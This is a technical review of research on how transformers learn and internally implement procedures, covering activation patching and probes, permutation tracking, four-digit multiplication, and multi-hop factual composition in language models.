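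Methods based on similarity get the hidden entry wrong. For example, if that entry is 011, which should give 0, the three patterns that differ from it in one cell all give 1. Gray proves that nearest neighbours and several related methods must fail in this way.

However, pattern matching as Chang and colleagues define it gets the hidden entry right. The visible entries 010 and 100 both give 1, so the fragments 01 and 10 agree when the third cell is 0. Replacing 01 with 10 turns the hidden entry 011 into 101, which gives 0, the correct answer. The same method works whichever entry is missing. When the task is treated as having three tokens, the hidden entry is therefore inside the 1-coverage. It is outside the 2-coverage because the third cell has only two possible values, and comparing the fragments at one of them requires the hidden entry.

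The network probably found the entry another way. Gray trained it to predict four steps, feeding its predictions for each step into the next. A wrong value at a hidden cell then caused errors in visible cells one step later, which training could correct. In a version with a wider rule and eight of 32 entries hidden, the network averaged 96.7% on the hidden entries when trained this way. It averaged 63.1% when trained to predict a single step, close to the 62.5% it would have scored by always giving the most common hidden value.

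This is shared-operator generalisation. The same rule applies at every step, so later steps contain evidence about an entry the network never sees directly. Gray's result refutes the idea that transformers can only interpolate between similar examples, but the missing entry could still be recovered from the training data.

### Using the same knowledge at both steps

A fact that a transformer can use at one step of a problem isn't automatically available at another. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained networks on 40,000 artificial facts and on two-step questions that combined 95% of them. The other 5% appeared only as single facts. Ordinary transformers with four or eight layers never learned to combine these, but a network that passed its input through the same four layers at least twice did after long training. In an ordinary transformer, the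 early layers handle the first fact and later layers the second, so a fact stored only in the early layers may be unavailable when the second step needs it. Repeating the layers makes the same stored facts available at both steps.

Changing the data can have the same effect. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept an ordinary eight-layer network but also trained it on every fact with a placeholder in front, which put the fact in the position of a question's second step. The network then learned to combine facts that had never appeared in a two-step question. This failed when only those facts had the extra format, or when the training data included no two-step questions. Apparently the network needed examples that connected the new format to questions it could already answer.

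### Learning one task after another

A shortcut that works on one task may make the next one harder to learn. Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, tested this with BERT and ALBERT, a version of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer. Each problem was a chain of variables, in which each variable either copied the previous one or flipped it, as in the lamp example, but the steps were given in shuffled order. The networks learned three such tasks in a row, with the same structure but a different kind of flip in each.

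Both networks learned the first task, getting all four variables right at the chain length used in training. On the fifth and sixth variables of longer chains, BERT did no better than chance, while ALBERT generalised. ALBERT also learned the later tasks faster. BERT benefited less from its earlier training, and one of its four runs failed to learn the later tasks at all.

When either network learned a new task, its accuracy on the old ones fell to near 0%. Guessing between the two possible values would have given 50%, so the networks were probably answering with the newest task's values. In smaller, six-layer versions, mixing in 1% of the old training examples prevented nearly all of this forgetting.

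Mixing in old examples helped less with problems that combined elements from several tasks. On the fifth variable of these problems, the small ALBERT scored about 35% without old examples and nearly 60% with them, compared with 85% when it trained on the combined task from the start. BERT showed a similar pattern. When the training problems combined the tasks gradually, ALBERT did about as well as when it trained on the full task, but BERT still did worse.

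Redman and colleagues attribute BERT's slower learning on the second task to a shortcut it learned on the first. Their evidence is that ALBERT attended mostly to the preceding step, as it would in a step-by-step procedure, while BERT's later layers concentrated on a single token in the first step. They acknowledge that these patterns don't prove which procedure either network used. The two networks also differ in architecture, so BERT's slower learning could have another cause. A more direct test would train two BERT networks on the same second task, one that had learned the shortcut and one that hadn't.

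## Reverse engineering: the procedures inside trained networks

Attention patterns were not enough to determine which procedure Redman and colleagues' networks had used. Researchers can get firmer evidence by reading a network's intermediate values, or by replacing them and checking whether the answer changes. They have done this in detail for two tasks, tracking rearrangements and multiplying four-digit numbers.

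### Probes and activation patching

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network keeps count of the button presses in the lamp example. They can train a probe:

1. Freeze the network, run it on many inputs, and record its internal vector at one layer and position.
2. Work out the true count for each input.
3. Train a small model, usually a linear one, to predict the count from the vector.
4. Test the probe on new inputs.

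A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, while a more powerful probe might do the computation itself. For instance, a large enough probe could learn to multiply two numbers given their digits, so its success wouldn't show that the network had computed the product.

Even a linear probe shows only that the information is present, and later layers may not use it. Zhang and Li's task has three running numbers, and one move adds the current *x* to *z*. In three networks, a probe could read the amount that a move would add to *z*. When the researchers copied in activations from a run with a different *x*, the probe's reading changed by 65–98% of the expected amount. When they copied only the component that matched this reading, the network's prediction for *z* changed by at most about 0.02% of the expected amount. When they copied everything that other positions read from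 the same position in the next layer, the prediction changed by 64–91%. The networks used information from that position, but apparently not in the form the probe had found.

Copying activations between runs like this is called activation patching. It usually works as follows:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect and have different answers. One is the "clean" input and the other the "corrupted" one.
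2. Run the network on the clean input and store its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted input, but overwrite the activations at a chosen layer and position with the stored ones. Let the later layers continue as normal.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards the clean answer.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, measure this with the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer, which they call LD:

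score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If LD is −4 on the corrupted input, 4 on the clean one and 2 after patching, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. A score near 1 means the patch restores the clean answer, and a score near 0 means it makes no difference. Patching therefore shows that certain activations affect the answer, but not what they represent, because one vector can hold many kinds of information.

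### Four ways to track a rearrangement

Li and colleagues trained language models to track rearrangements of three or five objects over 100 moves and give the arrangement after every move. Most of their detailed results come from Pythia-160M, a pretrained transformer with 12 layers. They considered four procedures that a network might use and predicted what patching and probing would find for each.

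In their patching test, the two inputs differ only in the first move. After a given layer, the researchers restore the clean activations at the first few positions and see how many positions this takes to recover the clean final answer. The table shows what this would look like with eight moves. "After 0 layers" means before the first layer.

| Procedure | How it works | Positions to restore after 0, 1, 2 and 3 layers | What a probe can read |
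|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Applies one move per layer | 1, 2, 3, 4 | The arrangement at one more position with each layer |
| Parallel | Finds every arrangement in a fixed number of layers | 1 until those layers are complete, then 8 | The arrangement at every position after those layers |
| Associative | Combines neighbouring stretches of moves, which double in length with each layer | 1, 2, 4, 8 | The arrangement at twice as many positions with each layer |
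| Parity-associative | Counts odd moves to find whether the arrangement is even or odd, then finds the rest by combining stretches | 1, 2, 4, 8 if both final arrangements are even or both odd; otherwise 8 from an early layer on | Even or odd at every position from an early layer; the arrangement at twice as many positions with each layer |

The associative procedure is the pairwise method from Liu and colleagues' existence proof. With eight moves, the first move's effect on the final answer passes through position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two and position 8 after three. Restoring only the first three positions after the second layer would therefore not recover this effect, because the network no longer reads it from any of them.

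Accuracy over 100 moves is enough to rule out the plain sequential procedure in a 12-layer network. Distinguishing the other three procedures requires patching and probing.

### Which procedures the models learned

The trained models consistently matched either the associative or the parity-associative procedure. Patching and probing gave the same result for which one a model used. Li and colleagues found no sign of the fully parallel procedure, even with three objects, where two counters would be enough.

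Several details of the parity-associative models fit the proposed first stage. With three objects, a probe at about the second layer gave the right arrangement a probability of one third, as expected if the network had computed only whether the arrangement was even or odd. Some early attention heads also concentrated on odd moves. In one model, the strongest of these heads gave significantly more attention to odd moves than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In the corresponding associative model, no head did so at more than about 3% of lengths.

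A parity-associative model therefore starts with the quotient solution at which many of Zhang and Li's transformers stopped, then finds the exact arrangement. Li and colleagues call the even-or-odd count a heuristic, although it always gives the correct parity. The second stage may be less reliable. They suspect that it combines the remaining information in a brittle way, perhaps partly from memory. If so, one network can contain an exact count, a systematic way of merging moves and some memorised cases, and calling the whole network either a heuristic or an algorithm would be misleading.

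Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences, then failed abruptly. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models did. Their accuracy on the arrangement and on whether it was even or odd fell at the same length, while parity-associative models failed on the arrangement first. The difference appeared early in training. Five GPT-2 models trained on gradually longer sequences were all perfect at 25 moves. At that stage, the two that learned the associative procedure could already handle 50 moves, but the three parity-associative ones could not.

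Which procedure a model learned depended heavily on chance and little on model size. Changing only the order of the training data could change the outcome, just as it changed the HANS scores of the 100 BERTs. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two procedures. Pretrained Pythia models mostly learned the associative procedure, while those trained from random weights mostly learned the parity-associative one.

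An intermediate training task could influence which procedure a model learned. Models first trained to predict only whether the final arrangement was even or odd then learned the parity-associative procedure. This worked even on pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the associative one. Other models were first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents, each of which used some arrangements more often than others. When these models started from random weights, they always learned the associative procedure, though it isn't obvious why. Training on random documents had no effect.

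For these comparisons, Li and colleagues classified models by how their accuracy changed with sequence length after 10,000 training steps, not by full patching and probing results, so the steering results depend on how reliable that early sign is. They also say that a procedure's expected patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence that a network uses it. For example, attention in the associative models looked roughly like a tree of merged pairs, but with redundant and crossing links.

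Networks can learn a parallel procedure on other tasks. Zhang and Li examined the networks that had learned to track a square under quarter-turns and flips, which requires only three odd-or-even counts, one of them limited to even-numbered positions. They changed one move at an odd position and one at an even position, then copied only the odd-position activations from the changed run into the original run. The answer moved towards what it would be if only the odd-position move had changed, and never towards the answer for the even-position move.

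The order of the two changes did not affect the result, whereas it would have in a network that followed the square's state move by move. This is good evidence that these networks count odd and even positions separately. In a repeat with two new networks and criteria fixed in advance, one network met all 18 criteria and the other met 14.

### Multiplying four-digit numbers

GPT-3's multiplication failures in 2023 were mostly on problem sizes outside its training data. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues studied failure on problems of the same size as those in training. They trained two-layer transformers from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, written with the units digit first. After ordinary training, the network got about 81% of the answer's digits right but fewer than 1% of whole products. It learned the two lowest digits and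 the highest one early, then the hundreds digit, but never learned the remaining four.

The researchers then trained the same two-layer design with written steps and gradually removed them. For 12 × 34, the steps would be 48, 360 and the running total 408. With each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the question and the answer were left. The resulting network scored 100% on the test without writing any steps.

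The two-layer design can therefore implement a working procedure, but ordinary training produced something much worse. The network learned a statistical shortcut that gets most digits right but almost never produces a correct product. Ordinary training doesn't fail in every network, though. Bai and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a two-billion-parameter model reached 95% accuracy.

To see what the failing network lacked, number the digits from the units upward, so that *a*₀ and *b*₀ are the units digits of the two inputs. Column *k* of the long multiplication contains every product *a*_i*b*_j with *i* + *j* = *k*. Let *s*_k be the sum of those products and *r*_{k−1} the carry from the column below. Then

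ĉ_k = s_k + r_{k−1}

The answer's digit is the last digit of ĉ_k, and the carry into the next column is whatever remains when that digit is removed. For 12 × 34:

| Column *k* | Sum of products | Carry in | ĉ_k | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Reading the answer digits from the bottom up gives 408. The running term ĉ_k summarizes everything the network needs from the lower columns. With four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on ten of the 16 digit products, four in its own column and six in the lower columns. Bai and colleagues call this a long-range dependency because the network has to combine information from many places in the input.

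### Storing and retrieving the partial products

In the successful network, attention does this in two stages. The hundreds digit of the answer, for example, depends on *a*₂*b*₀, *a*₁*b*₁ and *a*₀*b*₂, plus any carry from the lower digits. In the first layer, heads at the position of *b*₀ attend to *a*₂ and *b*₀. At the position of *b*₂, one head attends to *a*₁ and *b*₁, and another to *a*₀ and *b*₂. Each position then holds information about the pairs its heads attended to. To predict the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer attend to these positions and retrieve that information. Other positions supply the pairs from the column below.

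Bai and colleagues describe this as caching and retrieving products, but attention alone can't multiply two digits this way. A head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted sum of their vectors. The sum can identify the pair, but something else, presumably a feed-forward network, has to turn the pair into a product.

Two other tests compared the successful network with the failing one. In the first, the researchers changed one input digit at a time. The middle digits of the successful network's answers responded to all the inputs they should depend on, but not all of these inputs affected the failing network's middle digits. In the second, a linear probe predicted ĉ_k much more accurately from the successful network than from the failing one.

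None of these experiments used activation patching. The input changes show which digits influence the answer, and the probe shows that the running term is available, but neither shows that the network uses the running term to produce its output digits.

Bai and colleagues attached a small linear predictor to two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to output the running term ĉ_k at each answer digit. They added its error to the usual loss, so the network had to make that term available. This addition raised the two-layer network's score to 99%. The result also fits the diagnosis that ordinary training gives too little guidance towards the running term. But the extra loss also supplies the right intermediate values, and many tasks might become easier with such help.

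The repaired network's attention was similar, but not identical, to that of the network trained with written steps. One of the repaired network's heads attended at once to all the digits needed for an answer digit. Two networks with the same design and nearly the same score can therefore gather their inputs differently.

Tsilivis and colleagues' proof about hidden parities offers one reason why removing steps gradually might work. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove a similar result for transformers with several layers. With eight hidden bits, the steps are the parities of four pairs, then of two groups of four, then of all eight. Training begins with every step visible, then hides the parities of the pairs, then those of the groups of four. Each stage trains one layer, so the final three-layer network gives the answer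 in a single pass. The proof covers a simplified transformer with restricted attention and does not directly apply to multiplication.

### Whether the long-range dependency belongs to multiplication

Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that long-range dependency in multiplication appears only because researchers write the numbers as a single line of digits and ask a transformer to process it in a fixed number of layers. In long multiplication on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits.

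Wei instead puts two binary numbers on a grid, with the product *a*_i*b*_j in row *i* and column *j*. At each step, values outside the first column move diagonally towards it. In the first column, any cell with a value of 2 or more keeps the remainder and passes a carry to the next row. Each cell's next value therefore depends only on its current value and those of its immediate neighbours.

For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the first column changes as follows, with the units at the left:

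- **Start:** 1, 1, 0, 0
- **Step 1:** 1, 2, 1, 0, as the second column moves in
- **Step 2:** 1, 0, 2, 0, as the 2 becomes a carry
- **Step 3:** 1, 0, 0, 1, as the next 2 does the same

The result is 1 + 8 = 9. Wei trained a network with 321 parameters to apply this kind of rule, using numbers of two to six bits. The network then passed every test on numbers up to 4,096 bits, with 50 pairs tested at each of the longer lengths. The largest products took about 4,100 steps. Small transformers and a Mamba network, trained on the same grid, failed completely on numbers longer than those in training.

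This shows that a network can learn a rule for multiplying numbers of almost any length, but it is weaker as a reply to Bai and colleagues because the network gets a lot of help. The input grid already contains all the partial products in the right places. The network also trained on single steps of the correct procedure, which is at least as much guidance as written working. It can take more steps for longer numbers, whereas a transformer that answers directly has a fixed number of layers.

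In the comparison with other designs, single-step accuracy is also poor evidence that a network learned the rule. Wei reports that every network predicted single steps with 100% accuracy and failed only when it had to repeat them. But one network can't have learned the rule, because it sees only a single cell at a time and a cell's next value depends on its neighbours. Most of the training grids had probably stopped changing already, which would let a network score well by copying its input. The transformers may also have reached 100% without fully learning the rule.

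The two sides are partly making different claims. Bai and colleagues show that a small transformer trained in the ordinary way on lines of digits fails to find the dependencies it needs. Wei shows that another system can avoid handling them all at once. Even on the grid, the lowest bits can affect the highest one, but their influence travels one row at a time. Wei doesn't count this as a long-range dependency, so some of the disagreement is about what that term means.

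Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, tested layout more fairly by keeping the architecture the same. They used a six-layer transformer that multiplied four-digit numbers without written steps. It got 1% of products right when the digits were next to each other, and 89%, 80% and 78% in three runs with a space token between the digits. The 1% comes from only one run, but it is close to what Bai and colleagues found.

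Layout clearly matters, but perhaps not for Wei's reason. The spaces put the digits further apart, and the network still has to combine the same partial products. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that each space gives the network a place to prepare the next digit without also representing the previous one. The spaces also add positions for computation, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The network still learned the middle digits last. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar order when transformers multiplied a 40-digit number by a single digit. The networks learned the answer from both ends inward, whatever order they wrote it in.

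### Patching the carry

Satariyan and colleagues also did the patching that the earlier multiplication study lacked. They paired examples in which a column's products had the same sum, or nearly the same, but the carry into the column differed. For example, the products in the thousands column might add up to 23 in both examples. With a carry of 10, the total is 33 and the answer digit is 3. With a carry of 5, the total is 28 and the digit is 8. If the network stores this information in the space before the digit, copying the vector at that space from the second example into the first should change the first answer digit from 3 to 8.

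For the thousands digit, the copied vector produced the expected digit in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Copying vectors from other positions at those layers had almost no effect. For the ten-thousands digit, however, information about the carry first appeared at the neighbouring space, which the network uses to predict an even higher digit, and only part of it had reached the digit's own space by the fifth layer.

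The patch can't show whether the space holds the carry or the column's total including the carry. That total is the running term ĉ_k. Either way, the patch gives better evidence than a probe would that a transformer can compute something from the lower columns and use it for the next digit. However, the patched network is not the one Bai and colleagues studied.

The network's remaining errors were almost always off by one, which a small error in computing a carry would explain. Its vectors for the digits also form a circle in order of value, so a small error in position on the circle would also shift the answer by one.

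Pretrained models can make quite different errors. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, tested Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model that got 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit products right. When the model got the hundreds digit wrong, the digit was still correctly even or odd 91% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. An error of one would make an even digit odd or an odd digit even, so slightly wrong carries can't explain most of these mistakes. The smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B was more accurate across the whole test but showed this pattern much less strongly.

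## Pretrained language models: combining two facts in a single pass

To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model needs two facts, that Stevie Wonder sang the song and that his mother was Lula Hardaway. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Stevie Wonder is the *bridge entity* that connects the two facts. The model has to answer immediately because if it could first write "The singer is Stevie Wonder", it would then need only one fact, and a right answer wouldn't show whether its layers can combine facts by themselves.

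Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first hop, they checked whether describing the singer indirectly made the model recall Stevie Wonder internally. For the second, they checked whether strengthening that recall made the model use more of its stored knowledge about his mother. For certain types of relation, more than 80% of prompts showed both effects. On average, however, the evidence was substantial only for the first hop, and larger models improved on the first hop but not on the second.

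### Right answers without the bridge

A model doesn't always need the bridge. If many web pages mention both the song and the mother, it can learn to link them directly, which is a co-occurrence shortcut. It can also guess. If a prompt asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year, a model could correctly answer the United States without knowing the year, because that country has hosted the Summer Games most often and is also where Johansson was born.

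Yang also led a stricter test later in 2024. It excluded questions whose subject and answer appeared together in large public collections of text, and questions that a model could answer from only part of the wording. Models were scored only on questions for which they knew both facts separately. The best models got about 80% right when the bridge was a country, but about 5% when it was a year.

Companies rarely publish their training data, so public text is only a stand-in for it, and the filter may have missed some shortcuts. The 80% score is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of composition. The low score for years shows that knowing both facts isn't enough to combine them. Countries may be easier because ordinary text contains many facts that start from a country, such as its capital, and fewer that start from a year.

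### Facts that cannot have appeared together

Invented facts give better control because models cannot have seen the subject and the answer together in pretraining. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. When the models learned two invented facts separately, they recalled each one perfectly but did no better than chance at combining them. They could combine an invented fact with a real one, or two invented facts from the same document or prompt.

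The models succeed when one of the two facts is natural, which is strong evidence that they can compose facts in a single pass. Their failure when both facts are invented is harder to interpret, because a model may store facts learned in fine-tuning differently from facts that appeared in many contexts during pretraining.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested models on 100,000 individuals with questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" The models answered up to 97% of single-fact questions about held-out individuals correctly. But they usually failed to combine two facts about people who had never appeared in a combined context during pretraining, even when they could recall each fact separately.

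### What newer models score

For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote a new set of questions about natural facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The questions connect unrelated subjects so that the facts are unlikely to appear together in training data. Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%. Greenblatt also avoided phrases like "17th US president", which a model can treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

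| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four hops. Most of the two-hop questions have a number as the bridge, so they resemble the year questions that 2024 models nearly always got wrong. But the scores aren't directly comparable, because Greenblatt's include questions where the model didn't know one of the facts. Gemini's score is less certain because its written reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt worked around this and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning was hidden.

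The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. Without it, Gemini scored 46% on two-hop questions and Opus 4 scored 17%. The model processes the filler in parallel with the question, through the same layers, so filler allows more computation but adds no layers. The gain suggests that the number of layers wasn't the only limit on performance.

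Models are much better at looking up two facts in parallel than in sequence. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of questions correctly when asked to add two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equaled the sum, it answered 7.3% correctly.

By September 2026, models could handle longer chains. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, many of them newly invented. One group of questions asked for the inventor whose name is on a capital city's airport, then for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The versions differed in how they identified the city:

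| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

A direct link between the airport and the element can't explain why accuracy falls as the description gets longer, because the final answer is the same every time. But the 20% is weak evidence of composition, because most surnames have between four and ten letters and a guess would often be right. With only 20 to 50 attempts per question, the difference between 70% and 62% could also be chance.

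*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* (Raschka, 2026) discusses rumours that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its vectors through the same layers more than once. Astra may therefore not make a single pass in the usual sense. Subramani suggests that looping gives the model several chances to look up stored facts, while OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to greater intelligence.

Looking up facts in the prompt is a different task from recalling them from training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports that Astra correctly answered all 1,000 questions in a lookup test with chains of up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 got 63%. Models trained on less text can fail at two hops. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. Transformers with eight billion parameters,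 trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of other text to the prompt removed most of that advantage.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a model works through a question step by step, the bridge should appear in earlier layers than the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B with two- to four-hop questions from the MQuAKE dataset. When Llama 3 knew every fact involved, it answered 59% of two-hop questions correctly, but only 41% of three-hop and four-hop ones.

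For the questions the models answered correctly, the researchers used Patchscopes, which copies a vector from one layer into a placeholder in a second prompt and has the model continue the text. If the model writes "Stevie Wonder", the vector probably contained information about him. The table shows the average earliest layer at which this worked in Llama 3. They looked for the bridges at the last token of the subject's name and for the answer at the last token of the question.

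| Question | First bridge | Second bridge | Third bridge | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.6 | – | – | 10.1 |
| Three hops | 4.1 | 7.4 | – | 4.6 |
| Four hops | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

In two-hop questions, the bridge appears before the answer, as expected. With three hops, the answer appears before the second bridge, and with four it appears before the first two. Readings from early layers can be noisy, but with doubtful readings filtered out, Llama 3's answers to four-hop questions still appeared before the first bridge. In GPT-J, however, four-hop answers appeared after all three bridges, at layer 9.5 on average, though this is based on only 42 questions.

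Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related entities at once and later layers select among them. To test whether the early recall affects the answer, they added noise to the subject and copied the resulting activations, one position and layer at a time, into a normal run. They conclude that early recall at the last token can influence the answer, especially in the weaker model and on questions with more hops.

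A co-occurrence shortcut would also produce an early answer, so we can't tell from these results whether the model is making a quick guess or doing a broad search that later layers check. The usual order in two-hop questions doesn't prove that the model works step by step either, since the later layers might not use the bridge.

### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Researchers who train a small network from scratch can control which facts appear in combination. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on artificial facts and on some two-hop questions that used one group of those facts. The other facts appeared only by themselves.

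The network eventually answered new questions perfectly when both facts came from the group used in two-hop training. Later in training, it also improved when only the second fact came from that group. But it stayed near chance whenever the second fact had appeared only by itself, even if the first had been used in two-hop questions.

The network had identified the bridge entity by layer 5, so the first hop wasn't the problem. It also learned to represent the same bridge similarly whichever fact led to it. The researchers tested this by replacing the bridge's vector in a two-hop question with one from a different fact about the same entity. As training went on, the network more often gave the right answer despite the replacement.

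The second hop failed because the upper layers had never been trained to look up facts that appeared only by themselves. When the network answers a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into output. A linear formula predicts this conversion almost perfectly. In a two-hop question, the upper layers must instead use the bridge to look up a second fact.

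Two fixes support this explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on the single facts, supplying the inputs as internal vectors, and accuracy rose substantially on the questions the network had failed. They also made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, as in Kohli and colleagues' looped networks, and the network then generalised to all types of question.

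The results for pretrained models broadly agree. A model can combine a natural fact with an invented one but not two invented facts, probably because natural facts have appeared in many contexts, including some that require a second lookup, and invented facts have not. Still, nobody has shown that the upper layers of GPT-4o fail for the same reason as those of an eight-layer network.

Longer chains are also much harder for small networks to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style networks on chains of two, three and four hops. The training data required grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers required grew linearly. A network tracking a ball under three cups can use far fewer layers by combining moves in pairs. To do the same with facts, it would have to record where each pair of relations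 leads from every possible entity, which is impractical when there are thousands of entities.

### The identity bridge

Adding very simple examples to the training data can also make a network combine facts. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained networks on first facts, which lead from a subject *a* to a bridge *b*, and second facts, which lead from *b* to an answer *c*. The training data had no two-hop questions, which go from *a* to *c*, and the networks failed on them. They then added "identity bridge" examples, whose input and output are both *b*, and the networks answered two-hop questions. When the researchers kept only some of these examples, accuracy closely followed the share they kept.

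Without the extra examples, nothing in the training data shows that *b* as an output and *b* as an input are the same thing. Lin and colleagues confirmed this in GPT-2. They copied the vector the network produced after a first fact into the place of *b* in a second fact, and the network could not find the answer from it.

To explain the improvement, they analysed a one-layer model that gives equal attention to every token. Each input token adds a fixed score to every possible output, and the model chooses the output with the highest total. The invented scores below show how this can answer a two-hop question, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the relations in the first and second facts.

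| Input | Correct bridge | Correct answer | Other bridges | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *r*₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| *r*₂ | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| *a* + *r*₁ | **4** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *a* + *r*₁ + *r*₂ | 4 | **6** | 2 | 5 |

The relations only determine whether the output is a bridge or an answer. The specific answer comes from the 1 in the first row, which links *a* directly to *c*. If that entry were 0, the right answer would tie with all the other answers.

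No training example contains this link, but training creates it indirectly. The extra examples teach *b* to favour itself, and the second facts teach it to favour *c*. Gradient descent tends to find a table of scores *W* that solves

minimise ½‖W‖∗², with every correct output at least 1 ahead of its rivals

The nuclear norm ‖W‖∗ is smaller when the rows share patterns. Training on the first facts gives *a* a high score for *b*, so the solution with the smallest norm also gives *a* the rest of *b*'s pattern, including its high score for *c*. Lin and colleagues proved that, with one relation for each hop and enough entities, this solution answers every two-hop question correctly. Without the identity examples, the smallest-norm solution gets every two-hop question wrong.

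They call this a shortcut because the model never finds the bridge before the answer. The shortcut is always right in the simplest task, where each subject leads to only one answer. With more first-hop relations, a subject leads to several answers, and adding a fixed score for the relation is a poor way to choose among them. As the number of relations rose from one to nine, accuracy fell in the one-layer model, standard GPT-2, and 12-layer networks modelled on LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma.

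The similar decline suggests that the deeper networks use the same shortcut, but a network that looked up facts step by step could also struggle with more relations. Smaller starting weights or a stronger penalty on large weights restored much of the accuracy. With these changes, the vector for a subject and its relation moved closer to the vector for the bridge, as it would if the network had started to find the bridge first.

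Lin and colleagues also looked for direct links in pretrained models. They fine-tuned models on single facts, then tested them with prompts that left out the connecting relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of", which doesn't mention an author. Fine-tuning made the author's birthplace a much more likely completion for questions the models had learned to answer, but only slightly more likely for questions they still got wrong.

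The researchers take this as evidence that the models had linked the novel directly to the city. But a novel can't be born anywhere, so a model might process the prompt as if it were about the author and then combine the two facts. Either process would make the completion more likely. A better test would block the model's internal information about the author and check whether the model still names the city.

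## What it takes to show that a network runs a given procedure

Anyone who claims that a network runs a given procedure should be able to change one of the procedure's intermediate results inside the network and predict the effect on the answer. Researchers have defined this test precisely, but the definition is easier to satisfy than it looks.

### Three levels of description

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply them to language models:

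- **Computational:** what problem the system solves, and what the ideal solution is.
- **Algorithmic:** which representations and steps the system uses.
- **Implementation:** how neurons, chips or a network's weights carry out those steps.

One of Marr's examples was a cash register. The computational level covers the rules of arithmetic, such as the fact that the order of the items doesn't affect the total. The algorithmic level covers how the register adds, for instance whether it works in decimal or binary.

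A test score is evidence about what a network computes (the computational level), while the claim that it carries digits is about how it computes it (the algorithmic level). The network may also have learned to solve a different problem from the one on the test. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, when asked to count the letters in a list, was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if it was 29. They suggest that the gap arises because 30 is more common in text. Training on text prediction explains such errors better than careless counting does.

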